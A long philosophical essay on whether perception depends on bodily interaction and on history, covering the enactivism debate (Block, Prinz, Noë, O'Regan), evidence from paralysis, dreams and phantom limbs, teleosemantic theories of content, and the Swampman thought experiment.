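Ned Block raised the best-known form of this objection in his 2005 review of Noë's *Action in Perception*. According to Thompson and Cosmelli's *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), Block accepts that having a body and knowing how to use it help to cause our experiences, but denies that either is part of the experience itself. He asks what the smallest set of conditions is that would guarantee a given experience. Noë includes the skilled, active body in that set, whereas Block includes nothing outside the brain.

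Block illustrates his view with a brain that forms by chance from drifting particles. It has no body, but it is in the same state as the brain of someone having a certain experience. According to Block, it would have an experience with the same phenomenal character but not the same intentional content. So he can allow that something outside the brain helps determine what an experience is about, while denying that anything outside it determines how the experience feels.

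Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, likewise argues that Noë's evidence shows only that vision depends on movement, not that movement is part of vision. An image that moves with the eye, so that it always falls on the same receptors, soon fades from view. Noë takes this as a sign that vision requires movement. Prinz compares it to a lamp with a motion sensor, which shines only when somebody moves, although the movement is not part of the light. The comparison shows that one thing can depend on another without containing it. It doesn't show that this is true of experience, because we already know what a lamp's light consists of, while what experience consists of is still in dispute.

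Thompson and Cosmelli reply that enactivists are offering a way to explain perception, not specifying the minimum conditions for it. They also argue that keeping a brain working in a vat would require a blood supply that adjusts to the demands of active neurons, a pump, and a system for replacing oxygen and glucose. Since the brain generates much of its own activity, the apparatus would have to respond to that activity from moment to moment, and the brain would have to regulate the apparatus in return. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that such a vat would be a substitute body.

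This is plausible physiology, but even if a conscious brain needs a pump and an oxygen supply, it may not need a history of moving a body, for example by squeezing sponges. Noë has suggested that a computer feeding signals to the brain would in effect serve as its body. In O'Regan and Block (2012), *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"*, a written debate, Block replies that the same series of signals could reach the brain by chance, with no computer to serve as its body.

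A simulation that Barandiaran describes gives interaction a larger role. The sensory input of an artificial agent steering towards a light was recorded and played back to an identical agent that could not move. The two agents received the same input, but their internal activity was qualitatively different. Interaction can therefore shape what happens in a nervous system in ways that input alone does not. Block could accept this, however, because he too would expect two brains with different activity to have different experiences.

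The test case for this disagreement is one in which brain activity stays the same while the surroundings change. Prinz says Noë must show that experience could change in that case. Barandiaran answers that keeping a brain fixed would amount to mental death. But Prinz can make his point without freezing a brain, by imagining two brains that go through the same sequence of changes, one in a person catching a ball and the other in a vat.

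### Awake but unable to move

Prinz lists several conditions that impair movement but leave perception intact, including spinal cord injury, paralysis of the eye muscles and the wasting of motor cortex in Lou Gehrig's disease. In *Is perceiving bodily action?*, Aizawa (2019) argues that paralysis is a strong and underrated challenge to the claim that perceiving is a bodily action.

In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues inject him with d-tubocurarine, a drug that stops nerves from activating muscles. They gave him about two and a half times the dose needed to stop his breathing and ventilated him artificially. He remained conscious and could afterwards describe what had happened. In 1993 George Topulos and his colleagues reported that healthy volunteers also stayed awake under complete paralysis. Surgical patients are sometimes accidentally conscious while paralysed. In a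 study of nearly 12,000 operations, published in 2000, Rolf Sandin and his colleagues found 18 cases of awareness under general anaesthesia. The rate was 0.18% among patients given a paralysing drug.

Brain injury can have a similar effect. In locked-in syndrome, a patient is conscious but can usually move only her eyes, and in the total form cannot move even those. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues described a 21-year-old woman who had no voluntary movement after a clot in an artery supplying her brainstem. They played her lists of names and asked her to count how often she heard her own. An electrical response in her brain was larger when she counted than when she only listened, as it was in healthy women. She showed this response two weeks before she gave any outward sign of consciousness.

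These cases are strong evidence against the view that a person must be moving, or even able to move, to perceive. The evidence is better for hearing than for sight, since many paralysed patients have their eyes closed. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that perceiving involves the parts of the brain that prepare movement, because curare acts on the muscles and leaves the brain able to issue commands. According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, Susan Hurley used a case of this kind, in which someone with a paralysed eye seems to see movement. She adopted the explanation that the visual system still receives its copy of the command to turn the eye.

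Prinz rejects the weaker claim too, because damage to motor areas of the brain doesn't abolish perception. But the damage in his examples is always partial. Block allows that parietal areas that plan reaching might be essential for seeing colour, shape and motion. If they are, he could still say that seeing requires those brain areas but no actual reaching.

### Dreams, mental images and electrodes

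Dreams and mental images create a different problem, because the thing experienced isn't there to explore. In his debate with O'Regan, Block repeatedly asks for one sensorimotor law that applies to seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red, but not to the same experiences of green. He doubts there is one. To show that a mental image may have little to do with such laws, he asks readers to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees anticlockwise and place it on top of a J. The result looks like an umbrella. Block's own image of it didn't specify where the light was coming from or what would happen if he moved his head.

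O'Regan has a better answer for afterimages. A person who stares at a red rectangle and then looks at white paper sees a green rectangle, which seems to grow as the paper moves away, whereas a real one would seem to shrink. Block presents this as evidence that imagery and perception follow different laws. O'Regan replies that the laws explain exactly what the afterimage is like. It looks like a coloured surface because it stimulates the visual system much as a surface does, but an odd one because it changes size in the wrong way and moves with the eyes.

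O'Regan extends this answer to dreams by saying that the dreamer's brain is in much the same state as when it is tuned to the laws of red, so it is in effect tricked. Block responds that the common factor between seeing red and dreaming of red is then a brain state. O'Regan denies that this brain state is the experience. He says the experience is the interaction that the brain state normally makes possible. Even if this is right about someone looking at a tomato, a dreamer has an experience without the interaction, so O'Regan still has to say what her experience consists in.

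*Dreaming of a stable world* argues that the visual experience of dreaming is probably active, and that dreamers investigate the dream world with their eyes as waking people investigate the real one. If so, dreaming preserves something of the activity of looking. But when a sleeper moves her eyes to follow a dreamed street, her retinas receive nothing new, so her brain has to supply the next stretch of street.

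Direct stimulation of the brain bypasses the eyes. In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported implanting electrodes over the visual cortex of a 52-year-old blind woman. Stimulation through a single electrode usually made her see a small spot of light. When she deliberately moved her eyes, the spots moved with them. O'Regan can explain this as he explains afterimages, since the spots moved as if fixed to the eye. But the woman didn't have to explore anything to see a spot, and there was no actual light in front of her.

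### Separate pathways for recognising and reaching

Prinz bases another argument on the anatomy of vision. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale distinguish two pathways from the primary visual cortex. The ventral pathway runs to the temporal lobe and helps us recognise things, and the dorsal pathway runs to the parietal lobe and guides our movements. Their best-known patient, D.F., had damage to the ventral pathway from carbon monoxide poisoning. She couldn't report the angle of a slot, but she could post a card through it.

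If the dorsal pathway works outside awareness, the part of the brain that relates what we see to what we do is not the part responsible for conscious vision. Prinz thinks this contradicts Noë's theory. Block cites a related experiment by Goodale and Kelly Murphy, in which people reached for blocks placed 5 to 70 degrees from their line of sight. Their grip was about as accurate at 70 degrees as at 5, but by a standard measure their conscious discrimination was only about a tenth as good.

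O'Regan responds that what it is like to see things at the edge of vision includes being able to grip them accurately, as well as being unable to make out their details. This is hard to accept, because most people would be surprised to learn how well they can grasp a block they can barely see. They shouldn't be surprised if that accuracy were already part of their experience.

Barandiaran replies by questioning how separate the pathways are. Milner and Goodale themselves give the ventral pathway a role in planning actions and in controlling awkward or unpractised ones. For example, visual illusions can mislead people when they grasp with the left hand, but often don't when they use a practised right hand. These findings refute Prinz's statement that there is "absolutely no evidence" connecting the ventral pathway with action. They don't establish that conscious vision consists in that connection,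 since we would expect people to use what they consciously see when they plan an awkward movement.

Noë's more effective defence is that his theory concerns how things look different as the perceiver moves, not whether vision exists to guide action. D.F.'s skill in posting cards doesn't bear directly on that, because Noë can distinguish knowing how to reach for a slot from knowing how its appearance would change if one tilted one's head. The evidence about the two pathways therefore counts mainly against theories that explain conscious sight in terms of reaching and grasping. But this defence needs evidence that the ventral pathway registers the effects of the perceiver's movements, and Prinz sees no need to suppose that it does. He thinks the visual system can learn an object's shape equally well when the object turns and the perceiver stays still.

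### Derivative experience

Myin and Degenaar accept that dreams, imagery and experience in paralysis don't depend on interaction at the time. They explain these cases by extending their account of holding a bottle. That experience depends on both present stimulation and attunement, whereas a dream of a bottle depends almost entirely on the dreamer's past. They call such experience derivative, because its character comes from earlier interactions. They therefore regard dreams as further evidence of how deeply experience depends on interaction.

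Myin develops this reply in *Perception as Something We Do* (2016), where he argues that perceiving is a bodily doing even when the perceiver is motionless. In his view, the regularities that active perceivers engage with still apply in such cases. One could compare a motionless perceiver to a goalkeeper who stands still while the ball is at the other end. She is keeping goal because she is taking part in a game, even if she looks like someone who is just standing there. The comparison suits someone who gazes at a tomato without moving, because she could still explore it. It suits a dreamer less well, because she cannot explore the street she dreams about. Myin connects the dreamer's experience with action by appealing to her past, by which he means "the past itself, however, not its representation".

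Some evidence supports the reply. People who were blind from birth generally report no visual images in their dreams, while people who lost their sight as adults often still dream in pictures. In an experiment published in 2006, Ron Kupers and his colleagues trained blind people to recognise patterns that a device delivered to the tongue. When they then stimulated the visual cortex with a magnetic pulse, some of the participants felt a tingling on the tongue. How stimulation of a brain area feels thus seems to depend on how the person has used that area. Block can agree, since training and blindness both change the brain.

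### What the reply costs

Once defenders of the claim that interaction is part of experience stop requiring present movement, their claim rests entirely on past movement. They then have to choose between the present-state view and the historical view. O'Regan agrees that a brain in a vat would experience red if it were accidentally in the same state as the brain of a person seeing red. He adds that the vat must give the brain the perfect illusion of a physical environment, and that the brain must have completely encoded the person's history of seeing red things.

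The second condition can't require an actual past if a brain that formed by accident is to satisfy it. Such a brain has no history to encode and can only be in the state that a history of seeing red would have left it in. O'Regan's answer is therefore a version of the present-state view, and Block calls it a capitulation. That seems too strong, since O'Regan can still maintain that we understand why red looks as it does by considering interactions with red surfaces rather than neurons. But he has given up the claim that a perceiver must have taken part in such interactions.

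Myin's wording suggests the alternative, the historical view, although he may mean only that the past can affect experience without being represented. On the stronger reading, Block's brain would not experience red, and a chance-made duplicate such as Swampman would have no derivative experience either, however normally it behaved. Defenders of this view would have to accept that two brains could undergo exactly the same changes while only one of them belonged to a dreamer. The evidence from dreams, paralysis and inverting glasses is consistent with both views.

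Barandiaran looks for a position between these two. He grants that enactivists may have to "re-negotiate" their most radical claims about how far the mind extends beyond the brain. He argues that perceivers never have a whole object in view, so if they perceive its hidden parts through sensorimotor knowledge, that knowledge must have some basis in the brain. He suggests loops of activity between brain areas that prepare movements and areas that receive sensory signals. The brain could run these loops without moving the body, which would explain dreaming while keeping experience connected to action. But the loops are part of the brain's present state, so a duplicate would have them too.

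A weaker historical claim, that all derivative experience draws on earlier interaction, can at least be tested. If it is true, a person whose whole body, including the eyes, had been paralysed since before birth should have little or nothing to dream about. No known case comes close to this, because children with spinal muscular atrophy can move their eyes, and the woman in Schnakers's study had moved normally until her stroke.

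### Experiences with no matching past

It is easier to find people who have never made one particular kind of movement, such as walking. In 2011 Marie-Thérèse Saurat and her colleagues collected dream reports over six weeks from 15 people with paraplegia, five of whom had been paraplegic from birth. All five reported moving their legs voluntarily in dreams, and the group as a whole dreamed of walking about as often as people who could walk. If a dream of walking must draw on the dreamer's own experience of walking, these five should not have dreamed of it. But it is hard to know whether their dreams felt the way walking feels to someone who has done it.

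Phantom limbs raise the same question for waking experience. Someone who loses a hand often continues to feel it, and Myin and Degenaar can attribute this to her years of using it. But past use can't explain phantoms in people who were born without the limb. In 1997 Ronald Melzack and his colleagues described 125 people who had been born without all or part of a limb or had lost one before the age of six. About half of those who had lost a limb had phantoms, as did about a fifth of those who had never had it.

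Peter Brugger and his colleagues studied one such person in 2000. A.Z., a 44-year-old woman born without forearms or legs, had felt phantom limbs for as long as she could remember. When the researchers stimulated the sensorimotor cortex on one side of her brain with magnetic pulses, she felt sensations in the phantom fingers and hand on the opposite side of her body. This result makes it less likely that she had merely learned to talk about hands as other people do.

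A.Z.'s case is strong evidence against the claim that a person can feel a hand only if she has used one. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that experience requires some history of interaction, because she had been moving and touching things with the rest of her body for 44 years. Her brain may also have built up the phantoms from watching other people use their hands, as Brugger and his colleagues suggested. But in that case she came to feel fingers without the exploratory touch that is supposed to explain what feeling with fingers is like. An enactivist could say instead that she inherited a plan of the human body, and that her ancestors' use of their hands therefore shaped her experience.

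## Why do some theories make content depend on history?

A.Z., the woman born without forearms or legs, felt fingers she had never had. Her experience was about fingers, and it misrepresented her body. A theory of content has to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another, and how that state can be wrong. Many philosophers think a state can be wrong only if it is supposed to do something, and that what it is supposed to do depends on the past. They usually argue for this using the example of a frog.

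### The frog and the pellet

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of frogs' optic nerves while moving objects around inside a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects that entered their part of the visual field, but not to the straight edge of a large one. These fibres didn't respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, but they responded strongly when a fly-sized object was moved across the photograph. Likewise, a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, but will starve when surrounded by food that isn't moving.

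Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. The frog seems to have made a mistake, because something in its brain represented a fly, or food, and there was none. But if a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's state means "fly or pellet", since both cause it, and the frog is right. Anything else that triggered the state would also become part of its content, so the state could never be wrong. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, because each new cause adds another "or" to the content.

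A theory could exclude some errors by counting only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight and a healthy eye. But a pellet can fool a healthy frog in daylight. Defining good conditions as those in which the frog isn't fooled would presuppose the difference between correct and mistaken perception that the theory is meant to explain.

### How selection supplies a standard

Teleosemantic theories take the missing standard from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin. A damaged gland that can't secrete any still has this function, which is why we say it is malfunctioning. An organ may therefore not do what it is supposed to do, or even be able to do it.

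Most teleosemantic theorists explain this difference by the past. An organ's function, on their account, is whatever organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. Applied to the frog, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Some ancestral frogs had a mechanism that reacted to small, dark, moving things by sending a signal that made the tongue shoot out.
2. Such things were often edible, so these frogs ate better and left more offspring.
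3. The mechanism spread because it fed frogs, so feeding the frog is its function.
4. It fed those ancestors only when the signal coincided with something edible, so the signal is supposed to occur when something edible is there.
5. A pellet triggers the signal when nothing edible is there, so the signal is wrong.

This standard applies even when it is rarely met. Most sperm never reach an egg, but fertilising one is still their function. Likewise, a frog in a laboratory where people flick only pellets would be wrong every time. The standard is also independent of anyone's purposes, which matters if the theory is to explain original intentionality. A function that came from a designer's intentions would presuppose thoughts that were already about something.

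A drawback of these theories is that two frogs in exactly the same condition could differ in what their states represent, if only one of them had ancestors. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that the theories are controversial because they let an organism's history affect the content of its present thoughts, but that they have advantages over other naturalistic theories in explaining error. Some theorists count only recent selection as relevant history, because a trait can lose a function it was once selected for. Penguins' flippers, for example, evolved from wings that selection had favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function.

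Other philosophers look for a standard that depends less on the past. According to Bence Nanay, part of an organism has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A frog that came into existence this morning would benefit from snapping at flies but not from snapping at pellets. If he is right, error doesn't require a history. But critics have attacked Nanay's account of functions heavily, and it seems to need some way to limit which possible benefits count. For example, the frog would also benefit if its signal indicated approaching herons, but the signal doesn't represent herons. Historical theories can appeal to the benefits that frogs actually received.

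### Fly, food or small dark thing

Even so, the frog's history fits more than one description. Fodor imagined a pond where the flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Frogs that caught flies there also caught small, dark, moving things, so their history of selection seems equally compatible with either content.

The problem remains in a more realistic pond. Karen Neander imagines antelopes with altered haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture and become healthier. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin because of this whole chain of effects, so it is unclear which of them is its function. The frog's mechanism has a similar chain of effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog. A frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong if the signal means "food" or "fly",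 but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing", because a pellet is one.

Ruth Millikan chooses "food" because she looks at the systems that use a representation. In her theory, a representation passes between a producer and a consumer that natural selection or learning has adapted to each other. The representation's content is the condition that normally had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers exist. *Teleosemantics* applies this kind of analysis to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run up into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls represent those predators. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism fed ancestral frogs when the signal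 coincided with food, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time.

Millikan's theory also explains how a signal that has never occurred before can have content. When a honeybee returns from a source of nectar, it performs a dance whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees find the nectar because the dances correspond to its location according to a rule. The rule gives content even to a dance for a spot that no earlier bee had visited. So history can determine the content of a state that has never occurred before.

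Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. Selection can favour a visual system only for responses it is able to make, and a frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value. She concludes that the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". Light reaching the eye also causes the signal, but the signal doesn't represent the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse. On her theory, the frog that snaps at a pellet isn't misrepresenting anything. Frogs can still misrepresent things, as when one with a damaged thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

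Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to argue against Millikan's theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, even though the kimu would eagerly walk up to a red flag planted among snorf. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorf. She argues that what a state represents needn't be what causes it, since otherwise no animal could represent something as nutritious, a property that no animal can see.

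For perception, Neander's answer seems better. It fits Lettvin and his colleagues' finding that the fibres responded to size, curvature and movement, and the usual assumption in vision science that the visual system represents surface features before anything that lies behind them. If the kimu have experiences, it would also be odd for those experiences to represent the absence of an animal that the kimu may never have seen and couldn't recognise. But Neander's theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations. Thoughts about tomorrow need a different explanation, because tomorrow can't cause them.

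Some philosophers would leave the question about the frog open. Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy is harmless, like the vagueness of the word "bald", and that we have good reason to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires. This would explain why theorists still disagree about the frog. It also means that a history of selection can make a state capable of error without settling exactly what it represents.

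### Ancestors, learning and design

Natural selection gives functions to things that have ancestors. Fred Dretske's theory shows how learning could also give functions to an individual's internal states. In his terms, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if doorbells in the neighbourhood ring only when somebody is at the door. It would no longer do so if squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts. A bell can't indicate a visitor who isn't there, so indication alone doesn't explain how a state can be wrong. Dretske therefore proposes that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something, which it may fail to do.

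Suppose a rat hears a tone whenever food arrives in its dish. The tone produces a state in the rat's brain, and because this state indicates food, it comes to make the rat go to the dish. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited the state. If an experimenter later plays the tone without food, the state misrepresents, even though the rat's ancestors never heard such a tone.

But Dretske defines indication very strictly. As an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a state indicates food only if the probability of food, given the state, is one. If the experimenter had sometimes left out the food during training, the state would never have indicated food, so learning couldn't have recruited it for indicating food. Dretske can try to exclude such cases by requiring a probability of one only under certain conditions, but he must then specify those conditions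 without presupposing content. Millikan's theory avoids this difficulty because it requires only that representations were correct often enough for their consumers to benefit.

In 1986, Dretske gave learning an even larger role to solve a problem about bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with almost no oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. In this case, the magnets misrepresent their surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske answered that a creature can definitely represent something beyond the nearest cue only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. A dog that knows its owner by her smell can learn to recognise her footsteps and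 then the sound of her car, so there is no fixed list of cues that the dog's state could represent instead of her.

Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the dog dies and can't learn any more cues. Dretske could reply that cues the dog might have learned also count, though Loewer doubted that this would work. More seriously, the requirement seems to rule out error in inborn perception. It would mean that the newly hatched chicks that preferred points of light moving like an animal's joints could not have misrepresented the lights as an animal. By 1988, Dretske seems to have given up learning as a general requirement, though he still held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that can explain behaviour.

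Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines several sources of function to explain how representations that aren't conscious get their meaning without an outside interpreter. In his theory, a system must meet three conditions to have representations. First, it must produce certain outcomes robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes only just does. Second, something must have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival. Third, the system must produce the outcome by using relations between its internal states and its surroundings, such as a correlation between a state and the presence of food. Shea also allows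 a designer's purposes to take the place of a stabilising process.

The theories therefore differ in whose past can give a state its content.

| Theory | Can a species' past be enough? | Can an individual's learning be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Yes | Yes |
| Neander | Yes, for perceptual states | Not on her 1991 definition of function, which mentions only natural selection |
| Dretske | Not in 1986; later yes, but not for content that explains behaviour | Yes |
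| Shea | Yes | Yes; so can helping the individual survive, or design |

The right-hand column matters most for machines, which have no biological ancestors. A robot's states could have functions only through its training, its own continued operation or its designers' purposes. The designers' purposes are the least promising source of original intentionality, because the robot's states would then get their aboutness from the designers' thoughts. Training looks more promising if it resembles the rat's learning, but whether neural network training does is a further question.

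Whether learning is a form of selection is also disputed. Natural selection works through reproduction, in which successful types leave more copies. Connections in a brain don't reproduce, but some last while others disappear. Justin Garson argues that this is enough for selection, so selection among connections within a single brain could create functions. If he is right, an individual's own history can create functions as its ancestors' history does, but in less time. That history must have actually happened, so on the standard versions of these theories Swampman would at first have no functions, and hence no content.

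### Is a function enough for content?

Enactivists tend to distrust talk of representation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original version of enactivism denies even that minds pick up information from the environment. Hutto and Myin's objection to teleosemantics is more limited. Mann and Pain describe it and try to answer it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2021). Hutto and Myin accept that selection has given the frog a state that responds to certain things and guides its tongue towards them. They also accept that this can go wrong, and that the state's biological function sets the standard for what counts as going wrong. They call this directedness "Ur-intentionality", but deny that it amounts to content, because a state can guide a response to flies without representing that anything is the case.

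Hutto and Myin argue that the number of rings in a tree carries information about its age because the two vary together, but the rings don't represent the tree as being any particular age. They think that giving something the function of varying with something else doesn't turn this relation into one that can be true or false. They also expect content to present things in a particular way. Suppose Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested, but is upset when the grocer later tells him that Sam Clemens, a popular local figure, has died. Fred doesn't know that they were the same man, so his two beliefs are about one person but present him differently. Natural selection can't create such differences, because eating a fly feeds a frog however anyone describes the fly. Hutto and Myin conclude that content arises only with social practices, in which people make claims and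 hold one another to standards of truth.

Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory doesn't build content out of information plus function, though they concede that Neander's and Dretske's theories might. Tree rings can't be wrong about a tree's age, because nothing produces them for anyone's use. The frog's visual system, by contrast, produces signals for a mechanism that evolved along with it. The system and the mechanism together determine what each signal is supposed to correspond to, and Mann and Pain define that state of affairs as the signal's truth condition. If a passing shadow triggers the signal, the signal is false, which explains why the frog catches nothing.

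One could object that a thing can fail to match what it is supposed to without being false. A badly cut key doesn't fit its lock, but nobody calls the key false. Mann and Pain could answer that a key, unlike the frog's signal, isn't a signal between two systems adapted to each other. Hutto and Myin would still ask why that difference should create truth and falsity. Mann and Pain think that critics who ask for more must say what is missing, and that most haven't.

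The philosopher John Haugeland suggests something that is missing. He imagines birds that live among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have come to avoid yellow butterflies. A quirk of their eyesight makes them also avoid harmless butterflies with red and green stripes. Haugeland says we can't claim that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because normal birds of that species respond to both. To represent yellow, a creature would have to be committed to things having consistent properties, and it would show this commitment by being able to check a colour in more than one way. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself consist in functions, perhaps from learning or culture. Millikan could add that the birds' aversion represents poison rather than yellow, so every bird that rejects a striped butterfly is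 wrong. But that would make the birds wrong about poison, and they still wouldn't be mistaking the stripes for yellow.

Hutto and Myin think the missing element is a way of presenting things. Mann and Pain deny that content requires it. They explain Fred's reaction by saying that he tracks the same man with two separate mental structures, each linked to a different name. His beliefs have the same content, but they use different structures and so affect him differently. This explanation seems reasonable and makes it harder to insist that a state without a way of presenting things has no content. Mann and Pain also worry that the rest of the dispute may be merely verbal, because both sides agree about how the frog works and about the role of its evolutionary past.

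Both sides of this dispute appeal to the same history of selection. Millikan uses it to explain the content of the frog's state, while Hutto and Myin use it to explain what the state is directed at. But the dispute does affect which perceivers have content. If Hutto and Myin are right, neither a newly hatched chick nor a human newborn represents anything as being so, however long its evolutionary history. The same would be true of a robot that had learned to grip bottles, unless it also took part in practices of making and correcting claims.

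## Would an exact duplicate with no past perceive anything?

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past at all, not even the ancestors that a newly hatched chick has. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes his story, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. His body is reduced to its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into his exact physical replica. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write his articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says the replica can't recognise his friends, because "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". He also doesn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

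Davidson's reason explains why the duplicate can't recognise friends, since nobody can recognise a person she has never met. But perceiving something doesn't require recognising it. A traveller who meets an unfamiliar animal still sees it, and the duplicate might see the swamp in the same way. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, makes a similar distinction in setting out the case against his own historical theory. A duplicate of Papineau may be unable to represent his wife or Nelson's Column, because it has had no contact with either, but it would seem odd to deny that it can represent the wetness of the water it is standing in.

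### The argument against historical theories

Critics use Swampman against theories that make content depend on selection or learning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An exact duplicate of a perceiver, in ordinary surroundings, would have states that are about those surroundings.
2. A duplicate that has just formed by chance has no history of selection, learning or interaction.
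3. According to historical theories, nothing without such a history has states that are about anything.
4. So historical theories are false.

The second premise is part of the story, and the third follows from the standard versions of these theories. The first rests mainly on intuition, but Papineau describes another reason to accept it. We say that a frog's signal represents an insect partly because this explains when the frog succeeds, since it catches the insect if one is there. The frog's ancestry explains why it has the signal, but doesn't seem to help explain why it caught this insect. We could explain the duplicate's successes, such as wading to the bank and getting dry, in the same way.

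### Look-alikes and real kinds

Millikan rejects the first premise, but she starts by asking whether the dispute is merely verbal. William James described campers who argued about whether they had gone "around" a squirrel that kept moving to the far side of its tree. They had circled it but never got behind it, so the answer depended on what they meant by "around". Ordinary thinkers have a normal ancestry, upbringing and brain organisation. The duplicate has only the last of these, so perhaps whether it thinks also depends on what we choose to mean by "think".

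Millikan argues that human psychology, including its notion of belief, doesn't apply to the duplicate. On her view, sciences study real kinds, whose members are alike for a reason, so we can learn about some of them by studying others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs descend from common ancestors and selection keeps them similar. Humans form a real kind for the same reason. Davidson and his duplicate also form one, based on their identical inner structure, so someone who studied the duplicate could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But the only real kind that includes both the duplicate and the rest of us is the kind that includes all physical objects. The duplicate resembles other humans only by chance, and chance could just as well have produced something slightly different from Davidson, then something slightly different from that, and so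 on all the way to the Eiffel Tower.

This explains why a psychologist couldn't have learned about the duplicate just by studying people. But seeing can't require belonging to the human species, since octopuses see. Millikan could reply that octopuses' eyes have functions, whereas no part of the duplicate does, so no part of it can work properly or malfunction. Her case then depends on the claim that content requires functions that come from selection, which the critics deny.

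She also argues that the duplicate's present dispositions can't give its thoughts their objects. A state of the duplicate isn't about Davidson's wife merely because she tends to produce it, since her sister might also produce it if the duplicate saw her in the garden, and so might a look-alike in Australia if the duplicate ever met her. To exclude such cases, we need to know which conditions are normal for the duplicate. The conditions under which Davidson learned to recognise his wife could set that standard for him, but the duplicate has learned nothing. This is a good reason to doubt that its thoughts are about one particular woman, but a weaker reason to deny that it perceives anything. The frog's history doesn't settle whether its signal means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing", yet few philosophers conclude that the frog represents nothing.

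### Is history the nature of representation?

Papineau thinks the duplicate only appears to represent things. He compares it to an imaginary liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. XYZ wouldn't be water, because chemists have discovered that water is H₂O. Similarly, the duplicate passes our everyday tests for representing but lacks the history of selection that makes something a representation.

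The philosopher Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the two cases differ. Being H₂O is what makes a liquid water, rather than covering 71% of the Earth, because being H₂O explains the features by which we recognise water. But the present structure of someone's brain, not a history of selection, explains how it guides her to the bank, and her duplicate's brain has the same structure.

Papineau answers that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features go together across its members, not how each member comes to have them. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. Papineau finds a similar cluster of features in animals' representational systems. These systems respond to internal states in ways that suit distant conditions, and they usually have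 a range of related states, such as one for each direction in which an insect might be. They can identify the same thing from different cues, use intermediate representations, such as representations of edges, and adjust through conditioning. Such systems evolved many times, and sophisticated eyes alone evolved dozens of times. Common selective pressures explain why these features go together, so Papineau concludes that those pressures are the nature of representation, and that the duplicate "definitely wouldn't represent".

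Papineau's argument answers Schulte's claim that only a present feature could be the nature of representation. It gives us a reason to classify representations by their history, but that may not be what the critics were asking about. On Papineau's account, a swallow that formed by chance this morning isn't an aerial insectivore, because selection didn't shape it. A biologist might accept that classification and still report that the swallow catches flies. Similarly, one could agree that the duplicate doesn't belong to Papineau's kind and still say that it sees the bank. Papineau allows that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today.

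### How little history would be enough?

In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) accepts that a newly formed duplicate has no content but thinks it would soon acquire some. He agrees with historical theorists that content requires a standard of correctness. If a man has a heart attack and his duplicate appears at that moment with the same blocked artery, something has gone wrong with the man's heart, but the duplicate's heart was never supposed to do anything.

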